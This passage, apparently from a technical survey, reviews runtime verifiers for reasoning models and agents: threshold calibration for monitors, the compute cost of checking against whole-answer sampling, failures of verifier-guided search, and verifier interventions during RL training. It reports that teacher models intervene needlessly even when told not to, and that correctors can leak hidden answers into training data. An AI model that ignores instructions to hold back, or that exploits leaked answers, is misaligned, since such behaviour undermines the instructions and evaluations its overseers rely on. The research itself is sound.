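Bhat and colleagues checked the model against data only once, on the two telecom rules described earlier, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a validation. They estimated δ at 0.45 and γ at 0, and set β, β′ and φ_fix to 1. The data contained no false alarms, so the check could not test the part of the model that predicts harm. With the verifier running, the model predicts 69% long-run compliance, while measured compliance was 100%. Bhat and colleagues point out that the runs were short, but the formula doesn't give 100% after any number of steps. The measured figure is probably higher because interwhen blocks a forbidden call before it runs, so the violation never happens.

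### Errors the model would have fixed

Reasoning models often recover from a single bad step. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using 600 competition mathematics problems that nine open-weight reasoning models could all solve. They cut each model's own chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and disrupted it there, for example by adding a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. Then they let the model continue eight times. In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations were correct for nearly all problems. Larger models generally recovered better, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones.

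Li and Goyal found much poorer recovery in some models, but they inserted a long passage about a different problem, whereas von Recum and colleagues changed one step. These results probably overstate recovery on problems at the edge of a model's ability, because a model that reliably solves a problem has the knowledge to notice a wrong step in it.

Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text inserted into its reasoning could lengthen a model's chain of thought by more than 200%, so interrupting early may save computation even when it does not change the answer.

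Ideally, a verifier would interrupt only for errors that the model won't fix. *InT* (2026), a method for training models on corrections to their own reasoning, instructs a model reviewing a complete solution to count a mistake as critical only if it disrupts the line of reasoning and no later step corrects or disputes it. A runtime verifier can't apply this test because it can't see the later steps, but its designers could use the test to label training examples, so that the verifier learns to predict which errors the model won't fix.

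Another option is to label each interruption by whether it helped. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) does this for checks made after an answer. A Qwen3-4B model answers each training problem, then performs a check. The researchers record whether the check repaired a wrong answer or damaged a right one, and use these records to train a gate that decides when a check is worth making. The same records for interruptions during a rollout would directly measure whether interrupting at a given point helps, which is what a verifier needs to predict.

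### Teacher models that rarely wait

A simpler approach is to let a capable language model decide when to step in. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in a tutoring setting in *AI Assistants Overassist*, using a benchmark called INT-BENCH. A small "student" model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted 1,500 mathematics problems, code-debugging tasks and brain teasers, and solved 43%. "Teacher" models, which had the reference solutions, then read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, a teacher could wait or send one message, which ended its turn. The student then continued from that point with the message in view.

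The four teacher models intervened in 90% of episodes, on average 18% of the way through the reasoning. Where the student would have been right without help, GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 100%. On code debugging, they usually did so after only 50 characters, with hardly any reasoning to judge. In one brain teaser, a column of words changes step by step from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". The student had written only that the sequence starts with "BEETRO" when GPT-5.2 explained that reading the first and last words aloud gives the phrase.

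The interventions changed the answer from wrong to right in 25.5% of all interrupted attempts and from right to wrong in 5.4%. Going by the rates that Teo and colleagues list for each model and subject, about 38% of these attempts would have been right without an intervention. The interventions therefore corrected about two in five answers that would have been wrong and changed roughly one in seven that would have been right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the student's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the experiment did not include restarts without a message.

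In a second condition, the teachers saw the student's full reasoning, its answer and whether that answer was right, and then chose whether and where they would have intervened. They chose to intervene in 54% of episodes, on average 56% of the way through the reasoning, and in under 3% of the cases where the student was right. The net gain per intervention rose from 20 to 30 points, and only 1.2% of answers went from right to wrong.

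Part of that improvement comes from selection, since a teacher that leaves right answers alone has few chances to make them wrong. Across all episodes, the net gain was about 18 points without hindsight and 16 with it. These figures assume that the interventions Teo and colleagues had to exclude, mostly because they could not locate them in the text, would have done as well as the rest. Hindsight therefore produced about the same total gain with 40% fewer interruptions.

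A message can also raise accuracy by revealing the answer. To test for this, Teo and colleagues made the student answer after the message without further reasoning. On mathematics, this reduced the benefit, so the student had been using the messages to reason further. On brain teasers, the net gain fell only slightly, from 30 points to 27, and on code debugging it rose from 17 points to 24. In those two subjects, the student seems to have mostly copied or inferred the solution from the message. The messages also didn't reliably help the student with related problems later.

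When people acted as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, they intervened less often than the models (in 74% of episodes, compared with 94%) and later (on average 74% of the way through, compared with 24%). They also revealed the full solution less often, in 5.4% of their messages compared with 14.2% for the models.

Telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference on code debugging. Showing it 300 characters at a time only moved the intervention to the end of the first 300. It seems to have intervened whenever it had the chance.

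The tutoring role probably encouraged this. The main instructions told the model it was an expert teacher whose goal was to teach the student, and they set no penalty for interrupting. A good tutor may have reasons to speak even when the student is on course. When Gemini-3-Flash served as Wang and colleagues' monitor, which only had to report errors, it flagged 1% of correct solutions. As a teacher in INT-BENCH, the same model intervened on 13% of the mathematics problems that the student would have solved, by far the lowest rate of the four teachers. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests asking the model only whether a step is wrong and using a separate rule to decide whether to interrupt.

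The INT-BENCH results are also weak evidence about whether such interruptions would help a strong reasoning model, because the student was a small model without long reasoning and a runtime verifier normally has no reference solution.

### Calibrating a threshold

The usual separate rule is a threshold, which a designer can set from data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, calls CRC Monitor, after the statistical technique of conformal risk control. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a step's score falls below the threshold λ.

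The method counts false alarms per rollout, not per step. If a rollout would have ended in a right answer, any number of alarms in it count as one false alarm. In the 200-step example, a 5% false-alarm rate per step gave ten false alarms in one rollout, whereas with a 5% rate per rollout, 19 out of 20 successful rollouts would finish without any alarm. A rollout that contains an error but recovers also counts as a success, so the threshold has to let most such rollouts finish without an alarm.

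To set λ, the designer collects finished rollouts, labels each by its final answer, and keeps the n successful ones. Only the lowest score in each matters, because that score determines whether a given threshold would have triggered an alarm. If k of the n rollouts would have triggered one, the method requires

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the designer will accept. It then picks the largest λ that meets this condition, since a higher threshold also catches more errors. With 99 successful rollouts and a limit of 10%, up to nine may trigger an alarm. With 19, only one may. The added 1 makes the rule stricter for small samples, where a low false-alarm rate could easily be luck.

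This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate below ε on average over the calibration sets a designer might collect, but a particular set could still give a threshold that is too high. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below ε for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. The stricter version needs more data and catches fewer errors.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports tests of both versions on a standard set of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. The false-alarm rates stayed within the limits. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the basic version caught about 80% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, after roughly 35% of the reasoning, and about 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, after roughly 40%. A more complicated method, which weighs the whole history of scores, caught about as many errors but raised the alarm later.

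The same limit has very different consequences for the two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B only 26%. If both monitors run at the full 20% limit, 1,000 problems would give these numbers of alarms:

| Model | Alarms on wrong solutions | Alarms on right solutions | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 592 | 52 | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 180 | 71% |

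For Mistral, interrupting at every alarm makes sense even if false alarms do considerable damage. Interrupting Claude is worthwhile only if it is at least 2.4 times as likely to fix a wrong solution as to spoil a right one. A better model therefore needs a stricter threshold, and a designer who upgrades the model but keeps the old threshold may make a useful verifier harmful.

The designer can instead limit missed errors and choose the smallest threshold that meets that limit. The method does not limit both kinds of mistake at once, and a low limit on missed errors led to many false alarms, especially with Claude. Reducing both requires a better verifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the PRM with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms limited to 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about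 50%.

The guarantee assumes that new problems resemble those in the calibration set. It also covers only the first alarm in a rollout, because the calibration rollouts ran without interruptions. The calibration set contains no text written after a rollback and a corrective message, so a verifier that keeps running would need a second calibration on interrupted rollouts. One threshold applies to every step, although scores may drift as a solution gets longer. Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different steps as future work.

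### Small errors over a long rollout

A verifier can also go wrong without making any single large mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the verifier helps choose each next step. The ideal verifier gives every partial text a value, which in tasks with a right or wrong result is the chance that the model will finish correctly from there. The system picks each next step with a probability proportional to the model's own probability for the step times the verifier's value for the text including that step. If the values are exact, this produces correct results in the same proportions as sampling many complete texts and keeping only the correct ones, but small errors in the values can accumulate from step to step.

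In one example, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. The system then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two extra a's, well within the normal variation of about five either way. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, when the normal variation is about 50, so the output almost never looks like a typical valid string. Every string is still valid, so the error affects only how often each valid string appears.

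In their second example, which is more worrying for reasoning, the model writes a string of 0s and 1s, and strings with more 1s are better. The verifier's values are accurate but arrive one step late, so they leave out the latest digit. Both possible next digits therefore get the same value, and the system chooses between them at random, when it should pick 1 about 73% of the time. A runtime verifier can be late in a similar way, because a bad plan may look reasonable until the model tries to carry it out.

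A verifier's value that comes late is still useful if the system can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can either add a step or delete the latest one. The weights for adding steps are the same as before, and the weight for deleting the latest step is the verifier's value for the current text.

A higher value makes deletion more likely, and this cancels the verifier's errors. If the verifier overrates a partial text, the system enters that text too often but also backs out of it more often. In the letter example, away from the ends of the string, a move from a text ending in "a" is a deletion 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a text ending in "b". If a final check scores finished texts exactly, the remaining bias disappears when the process runs long enough.

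Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for a verifier whose values are never off by more than a fixed factor. The number of moves then grows roughly with the square of the text's length, whereas the work can grow exponentially when a system samples whole texts and rejects the bad ones. That is still a lot of computation for a long chain of thought, since about half of the moves undo earlier ones. They also prove a weaker guarantee for verifiers that are accurate only on average. A PRM that consistently gives high scores to a certain fallacy could violate both conditions, and then neither guarantee would apply.

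The experiments on VGB are small, and none involved a long chain of thought. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the method without backtracking, with an average error of 70 against 92. The two methods' test cases were about equally varied. In a synthetic task designed so that the verifier would learn some values late, VGB found correct results faster.

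The rollbacks in interwhen and the algebra checker are a more limited form of backtracking. They happen only after a flag and return to a point fixed in advance, so a step that has passed its check usually stays even if later steps cast doubt on it. Interwhen can still catch an old error because it checks all the reasoning so far. If a verifier scores only the latest step, it can't recheck earlier ones, but its designer could let a run of low scores trigger a longer rollback, to a point before the scores began to fall.

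## What runtime checking costs compared with sampling whole answers

The compute used to run a verifier could instead generate additional whole answers, so a checked rollout should be compared with several unchecked ones. The comparison includes the tokens the model generates, the tokens the verifier reads and writes, the time the user waits, and the memory the system uses. Reducing one of these often increases another. Running checks in parallel with generation removes most of the waiting, but the verifier still processes as many tokens.

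### A cost formula and a worked example

Measured in tokens, the cost of one checked rollout is

C = L + n·c + D

where L is the length of the finished rollout, n is the number of checks, c is the cost of one check, and D is the text that the system discards and the model has to write again. Best-of-N costs N(L + s), where s is the cost of scoring one finished answer. For the algebra checker, c is practically zero, and the total overhead is only 6 to 7% of the tokens. When the checker is a language model, n·c can be far larger than L.

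Suppose a rollout is 8,000 tokens long and a PRM checks it every 200 tokens, which makes 40 checks. If the PRM starts from the beginning at each check, it processes 200 + 400 + … + 8,000 = 164,000 tokens. If it caches its earlier computation, it processes only the 200 new tokens at each check, or 8,000 in total.

| System (hypothetical) | Tokens written | Tokens the verifier reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
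| One rollout, PRM rereads the whole prefix | 8,000 | 164,000 |
| One rollout, PRM with a cache | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| One rollout, critic with a cache that writes 100 tokens per check | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Best of 2, PRM scores finished answers | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Best of 11, PRM scores finished answers | 88,000 | 88,000 |

Ignoring discarded text, checking one rollout with a cached PRM takes half as much compute as best-of-2, because the PRM reads each solution once in both cases. Without the cache, one checked rollout takes about as much compute as best-of-11. Rereading grows with the square of the rollout's length, so the PRM would read 648,000 tokens to check a 16,000-token rollout.

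These totals treat the two models as equally large. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* that generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If reading a token takes the same amount, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that reads 164,000 tokens does as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter model writing about 35,000, which is still more than four extra rollouts.

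A cached entry stays valid only while the text before it stays the same. After a rollback, the system drops the entries past the rollback point, and the earlier ones remain valid. But if the verifier's prompt puts changing text before the reasoning, such as the number of the paragraph to judge, the verifier has to reprocess everything after that text whenever it changes.

The cache also takes memory. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens. Eleven parallel rollouts need eleven caches. A separate verifier needs its own cache and room for its parameters. A fork of the main model can share the main run's cache, so it needs less memory than the amount of text it reads would suggest.

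Best-of-N has an advantage in waiting time if there is spare hardware, because the rollouts can run in parallel and the user waits only for the slowest one and the scoring. A runtime correction makes a rollout longer because the model has to write the replacement text after the text it replaces.

### The same checkers during and after generation

The table takes Bhat and colleagues' comparison of answer-only and runtime checking and adds the amount of text generated. Both methods used the same code-based checkers and allowed up to four attempts. Text is measured relative to a single plain rollout and includes what the forks write but not what they read.

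| Task | Answer-only accuracy | Answer-only text | Runtime accuracy | Runtime text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 88.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.8% | 100% | 85.3% | 154% |
| VERINA-CODE (Lean programs) | 64.0% | 216% | 76.5% | 226% |
| VERINA-SPEC (Lean specifications) | 33.3% | 270% | 42.3% | 279% |
| Large logic grid puzzles | 97.4% | 145% | 99.5% | 117% |

The gains on the maze and map questions, where the final check triggered almost no retries, can't be attributed to timing alone. The runtime system adds roughly 1,500 tokens per maze and 3,900 per map, about as many as five forks write on each task.

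The Lean programs are a better test of timing because both systems retried often and generated nearly the same amount of text. The runtime system scored 12.5 points higher. A single runtime-checked rollout reached 71.6% with 134% of the text and beat four answer-checked attempts, which used much more. But Bhat and colleagues don't report whether the answer-only system received the compiler's error messages when it retried. If it didn't, part of the gap comes from the feedback rather than its timing.

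A program can fully check a finished answer to the large logic puzzles. The runtime system reached 97.4% accuracy with two attempts and 113% of the text, while the answer-only system needed four attempts and 145% of the text to match it. As in the Game of 24, early checking mainly reduced the amount of text.

Bhat and colleagues also tested best-of-4 with the model itself, rather than the code-based checkers, choosing the answer. On the Lean programs, this used four times the text of a single rollout and scored 56.6%, barely above the single rollout's 56.1%. Tree of Thoughts, a search method in which the model rates its own partial solutions, used 17 times the text and scored 51.9%. We can learn little from either result about when to check, because the model was a much weaker judge than the code-based checkers.

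### How often to check

For a single rollout, frequent checks cost more to run but leave less text to discard. Suppose the verifier checks every k tokens, catches e errors, and discards everything from the error onwards. If errors fall evenly between checks, each one costs k/2 discarded tokens on average, so the overhead is

(L/k)·c + e·k/2

The overhead is smallest when the interval between checks is k = √(2Lc/e), where L is the rollout length in tokens, c is the number of tokens per check, and e is the number of errors. In an 8,000-token rollout with two errors and a critic that uses 100 tokens per check, the best interval is about 890 tokens and the overhead is about 1,800 tokens. Checking every 200 tokens would raise the overhead to 4,200 tokens. If a check takes only one token, the best interval drops to about 90 tokens. The formula does not account for accuracy, and older errors may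 also be harder to repair.

Chen and colleagues studied the same question for stepwise search. In their method, VG-Search, the system keeps the best few partial solutions and extends each by g − 1 steps without checking. It then writes several alternatives for the next step of each solution, scores them, and again keeps the best. With g = 1 this is ordinary beam search, and with g equal to the length of the solution it is best-of-N. The total compute is

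2B(S/g)·[T(g − 1 + M)·P₁ + αM·P₂]

Here B is the number of solutions kept, S the number of steps in a solution, M the number of alternatives, and T the average number of tokens per step. P₁ and P₂ are the parameter counts of the generator and the verifier, and α depends on the verifier. With four alternatives, beam search writes and scores twelve steps for every three it keeps. If it checks only every third step (g = 3), it writes six and scores four, so sparser checking reduces both generation and verification.

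The best interval between checks depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong generator for these problems, did best with a check every three steps. It scored about 88% on a standard set of mathematics problems with a quarter of the compute that beam search needed for 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special mathematical training, did best with a check at every step. Frequent checks also worked better at small compute budgets. At larger budgets, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used every second step outperformed a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step.

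Sparse checks lose so little partly because the scores often change little between nearby steps. With one small PRM, more than half of the differences between scores two steps apart were below 1% of the score range. On harder competition problems, every generator-verifier pair tended to do better with sparser checks when the budget was medium or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more on those problems, or that the PRM's step scores may be less reliable on them.

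*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its theory, called GRACE, checking every step works better with large budgets and hard problems, while scoring whole answers works better with small budgets and easy problems. Part of the disagreement arises because the verifier in GRACE only ranks finished solutions, so finer checking makes the ranking more accurate but never redirects generation.

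The theory also contains a basic error. It gives the probability of choosing a correct answer as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ(1 − P), where δ is the chance that one solution is correct, N is the number of solutions, and P is the chance that the verifier picks a correct one. If P is zero, the result should be zero, but with δ = 0.5 and N = 2 the formula gives 75%.

Krasniqi and colleagues' experiments don't fit their claim about budgets either. With 32 samples, scoring whole answers beat step-level beam search on easy problems, 89.7% to 87.4%. On hard problems the step-level method led at both budgets, 43.8% to 41.2% with four samples and 63.1% to 55.4% with 32. In their data, the best interval between checks therefore seems to depend more on difficulty than on budget. Their adaptive method's lead on one competition set, 36.7% to 33.3%, amounts to one problem out of 30.

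I would put more weight on Chen and colleagues' results, but they come from search over short solutions by fairly small models.

 Anyone running a verifier on long rollouts will still have to tune the interval for their own model and tasks.

### Why guided search can fall behind plain sampling

More computation doesn't always help a search that relies on an imperfect verifier. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

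With one finished solution per problem, PRM-guided search scored more than 20 points higher than sampling whole answers on grade-school problems. With 16 solutions, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on those problems and nearly 30 on the harder set. The gap was generally wider on difficult problems and on problems unlike those in the training data, where search should be most useful.

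To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used a verifier trained to predict whether a partial solution will succeed. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written valid partial solutions at some step and the verifier had discarded them all. Further search from the remaining ones is then unlikely to help. For example, if a verifier has a 97% chance of keeping at least one valid partial solution at each selection, the chance that one survives ten selections is only 74%. Plain sampling never discards anything, so its coverage keeps rising as it draws more answers.

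Coverage overstates how well plain sampling would work in practice, because a real system must still pick one answer from the 32. But the comparison favours search by matching the number of finished solutions rather than the compute used. The search wrote eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, so it used far more compute for each finished solution.

A runtime verifier that resamples flagged steps can have the same problem. If it consistently flags a valid but unusual approach, extra attempts will only push the model towards approaches the verifier accepts.

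### Accepting steps at random

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reduces this risk by making the selection random. The model proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability (V·Q)^α. V and Q are scores between 0 and 1. V estimates whether the step is correct, and Q estimates whether the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. A higher α gives these scores more weight. After five rejections, the system chooses at random among the five proposals, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote on their answers.

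A valid step with a poor score may still be kept, and one bad decision affects only one of the five solutions. The second score, Q, penalizes steps that are valid but make no progress, which may score highly on V alone.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Accuracy is the average over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The text and compute figures are per problem on one of the mathematics sets.

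| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated | Compute (trillion operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| The same, with votes weighted by the PRM | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search with step scores | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Guided self-consistency generates about as many tokens as 25 plain samples, but it uses 6.5 times as much compute as those samples because the verifier is much larger than the generator. That is enough compute for about 160 plain samples, although majority voting gains less from each additional sample.

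The vote weighted by the PRM is a closer comparison, since it uses nearly as much compute for verification, but after generation. Guided self-consistency was 3.7 points more accurate and used about 15% more compute. The difference was only 0.6 points on the mathematics set closest to the PRM's training data and 8.3 points on the logic puzzles. Part of the gain comes from the additional score Q, not from earlier checking. With V alone, guided self-consistency averaged 61.8%.

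Beam search with step scores did worse on average than a single sample while using about 160 times the compute. It helped in mathematics but lowered the science score from 56.0% to 44.8%. Its accuracy on problems outside the PRM's training data also declined with larger budgets, as we would expect from the results of Yu and colleagues.

### Drafting steps with a small model

Checking can also save money if it lets a cheap model do most of the writing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and a large one checks them all at once, which is faster than if it wrote them one by one. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) applies the idea to whole reasoning steps in a system called SpecGuard. The small model drafts a step, and the large model rewrites it only if it fails a check.

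SpecGuard needs no separate verifier. The small model writes 16 versions of each step, and the system picks the one most similar in meaning to the rest. It then computes two scores from the model's internals. One is the probability of the least likely token in the step. The other uses attention weights to measure how strongly each token draws on the problem and the accepted steps, and takes the lowest value. If a weighted average of the two scores falls below 0.7, the large model writes 16 versions and the system picks one in the same way.

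With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter large model, SpecGuard scored 85.4% on a standard mathematics set. The large model alone scored 83.0%, or 84.9% with a majority vote. SpecGuard was about 11% faster than a similar system that checks steps with a process reward model, but that comparison doesn't measure its speed against the large model alone. Writing 16 drafts of a step with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing the step once with the large one, even if every draft passes.

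A simpler version, which writes one draft per step, scored 83.6%. It saves computation on writing whenever more than about 21% of drafts pass. The large model still has to read the accepted steps before it can take over, but reading is faster than writing.

The attention score also takes memory to compute. An 8,000-token text has 64 million attention weights for each attention head in each layer. Purohit and colleagues keep only the weights from the last three layers and drop any below 0.01, with little loss of accuracy.

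More candidates again lowered accuracy in the system with the PRM, from 82.4% with one draft per step to 78.0% when the PRM chose the best of 16. In one example, the PRM gave a score of 0.96 to a step that added 175, 140 and 280 and got 535 instead of 595, a mistake that a program could have caught with almost no compute.

### Choosing an agent's next command

Sampling whole answers takes more resources for agents, because every attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. At each step, the agent proposes eight candidate commands and a verifier chooses one to run. The verifier selects actions rather than interrupting the reasoning, but the study shows how much the format of a check affects the resources it needs.

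The agent in the table is TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that also serves as its own verifier.

| How the verifier judges eight candidates | Calls per command | Verifier tokens written per run | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No verifier, one candidate | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| All eight together | 1 | 600 | 51.0% |
| One at a time | 8 | 7,000 | slightly above 51.0% |
| In pairs | 28 | 125,700 | 54.8% |

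Comparing pairs took about 200 times as many verifier tokens as judging all eight together, for a gain of under four points. Using a better verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, made far more difference. When it judged all eight together, the agent solved 68.0% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens are more expensive, so a token count alone would understate the cost of that improvement.

Kang and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways. They trained a copy of TMAX-9B on 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's pairwise judgements, which raised the success rate with pairs to 57.1%. They also had the verifier output only its choice, without reasoning. This cut the total token cost by 21 to 24% and improved the success rate for TMAX-9B, but it lowered the success rate for a smaller model and a larger one.

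One run with the trained verifier succeeded as often as choosing the best of five complete runs, at about a third of the estimated token cost. That estimate uses prices of $0.08 per million tokens read and $0.13 per million written. At those prices, a verifier without a cache in the 8,000-token example would cost nearly 13 times as much as writing the rollout, because it would have to reread earlier tokens.

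Checking each command also worked well with whole-run sampling. Choosing the best of three runs that each used the trained verifier solved 66.3% of the tasks, while choosing the best of seven ordinary runs solved 59.2% and cost more.

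## Interrupting a model during its training

A runtime verifier used only after training doesn't change the model, so it has to run every time the model answers a question. Several research groups have therefore moved the verifier into training. It corrects some of the model's rollouts, and the model learns from the results, so that it may later solve similar problems without the verifier.

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. Training treats every step in a rollout alike, so if a model reasons soundly for fifty steps and then makes an error, the fifty sound steps are discouraged too. Such late errors are common on hard problems. In the failed rollouts that *InT* examines, more than 60% of first errors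 came after the fiftieth step.

### A group of eight failures

The problem is worse when every attempt fails. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for each problem and compares them with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Now suppose a verifier corrects one of the eight attempts partway through, and that attempt succeeds.

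| Group | Mean reward | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of the success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight failures | 0 | 0 | – |
| Seven failures, one corrected success | 0.125 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

*InT* reports that, on a set of Olympiad-level problems, over 80% of groups of attempts contained no success at the start of training. More attempts would hardly help, since resampling from just before the first error succeeded only 0.07% of the time on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row. Replacing the wrong step with a corrected one raised this to 1.56%. The model wrote the correction itself by comparing its attempt with a reference solution, and without the reference the rate was only 0.17%. Even at 1.56%, most groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so a single correction is often not enough on the hardest problems.

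*InT* corrects rollouts after they have finished. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also waits until a whole group has failed, then has the model try again with written feedback on what went wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Correcting the model during the rollout is therefore one of several ways to get a success out of a failed group. It is most useful for agents, because an early mistake fills the context with misleading results that a later correction would have to undo.

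### ProCeedRL

*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search the web or carry out simulated household tasks. After each action, a critic reads the history, the action and the environment's response, then gives a score from 0 to 10 and writes a short critique. If the score is 3 or lower, the system rewinds both the agent and the environment, and a refining model uses the critique to write a different action. Where the system cannot undo an action, the critic judges it before it runs.

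The agent can fill all of these roles itself, and it was its own critic on the household tasks. On the search tasks, the critic was DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The critic does not receive the reference answer, so it cannot leak it from its input, although a larger model may already know some of the answers.

ProCeedRL runs half of each group of eight rollouts with the critic and half without, and rewards every rollout only for its final outcome. When a corrected rollout fails, ProCeedRL leaves the inserted actions out of training, because pushing their probability down could destabilise the model. When a corrected rollout succeeds, the model trains on the inserted actions, with each inserted token weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the model's own probability for that token. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so the model learns more from inserted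 tokens it was moderately likely to write than from those it was almost certain to write or to avoid. The model's own tokens have a weight of 1.

Gao and colleagues compared ProCeedRL with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and gave both about the same compute for generation. Averaged over five search benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 37.3% with ProCeedRL and 33.5% with DAPO. On unfamiliar household tasks, it scored 55.2% with ProCeedRL and 53.2% with DAPO, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse with ProCeedRL.

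When the system rewound about twice as many actions, the search average fell to 31.1%, below DAPO's. Gao and colleagues note that rewriting an action that was already good can confuse the agent, so a critic that interrupts too readily may harm training as well as performance at run time.

### Rollout-Time Intervention

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RTI, that interrupts the model less often but gives the correcting model far more information. RTI first samples a group of rollouts as usual and intervenes only if all of them fail. It then runs one more rollout, in which the model being trained also plays three other roles.

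A validator compares each step with the criteria used to grade the task, such as a list of required tool calls, and flags only errors likely to make the attempt fail. A corrector, which also has the criteria, rewrites the step in the agent's own style, as if the change followed from the conversation so far. A leak checker then rejects the rewrite if it mentions a hidden answer, invents a tool result, or uses values that contradict the visible history. In a typical telecom failure, the agent repeatedly calls a tool that works only on the customer's phone. The corrected step asks the customer to use the tool instead.

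The rewrite must also be natural for the model. To test this, RTI removes the hints and computes the step's perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the step's tokens. The perplexity can be at most 5, so the geometric mean must be at least 0.2. If the corrected rollout succeeds, it replaces one of the failures, as in the example above.

Unlike ProCeedRL, RTI gives extra weight, up to a fixed limit, to the inserted tokens that the hints made more likely, since those tokens probably carry the correction. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed a task in one attempt after different kinds of training. LUFFY, one of the comparison methods, mixes complete successful rollouts from a stronger model into training.

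| Training method | Navigation | Telecom support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 36.8% |
| LUFFY | 36.0% | 49.1% |
| RTI | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| RTI without the leak checker | 26.0% | 38.6% |
| RTI without the perplexity limit | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| RTI without extra token weights | 55.3% | 60.5% |

The leak checker matters most. Without it, RTI does worse than GRPO on navigation, even with the perplexity limit in place. The limit may not be enough because a single leaked value raises the perplexity of a long step only slightly. Suppose a 100-token step contains one leaked value to which the model, without hints, gives a probability of one in a million, while every other token has a probability of 0.5. The step's perplexity is 2.3, well under the limit of 5. The extra weighting may then make things worse, because the hints make leaked values more likely.

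The checker may also miss some leaks. If several actions look reasonable and the corrector picks the right one because it has the list of required calls, the text won't show that it used the list. The model would then learn to make a choice that the visible evidence doesn't justify.

With the stronger Qwen3.5-9B, RTI beat GRPO by only 1 to 7 points on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, a set of 20 tasks that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, RTI scored 85.0% and GRPO scored 52.5%. Chen, Ding and colleagues made training data specifically for those tasks, so this result shows that the model can learn particular hard tasks, but the result is weaker evidence of its general ability.

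### One model that reasons and checks

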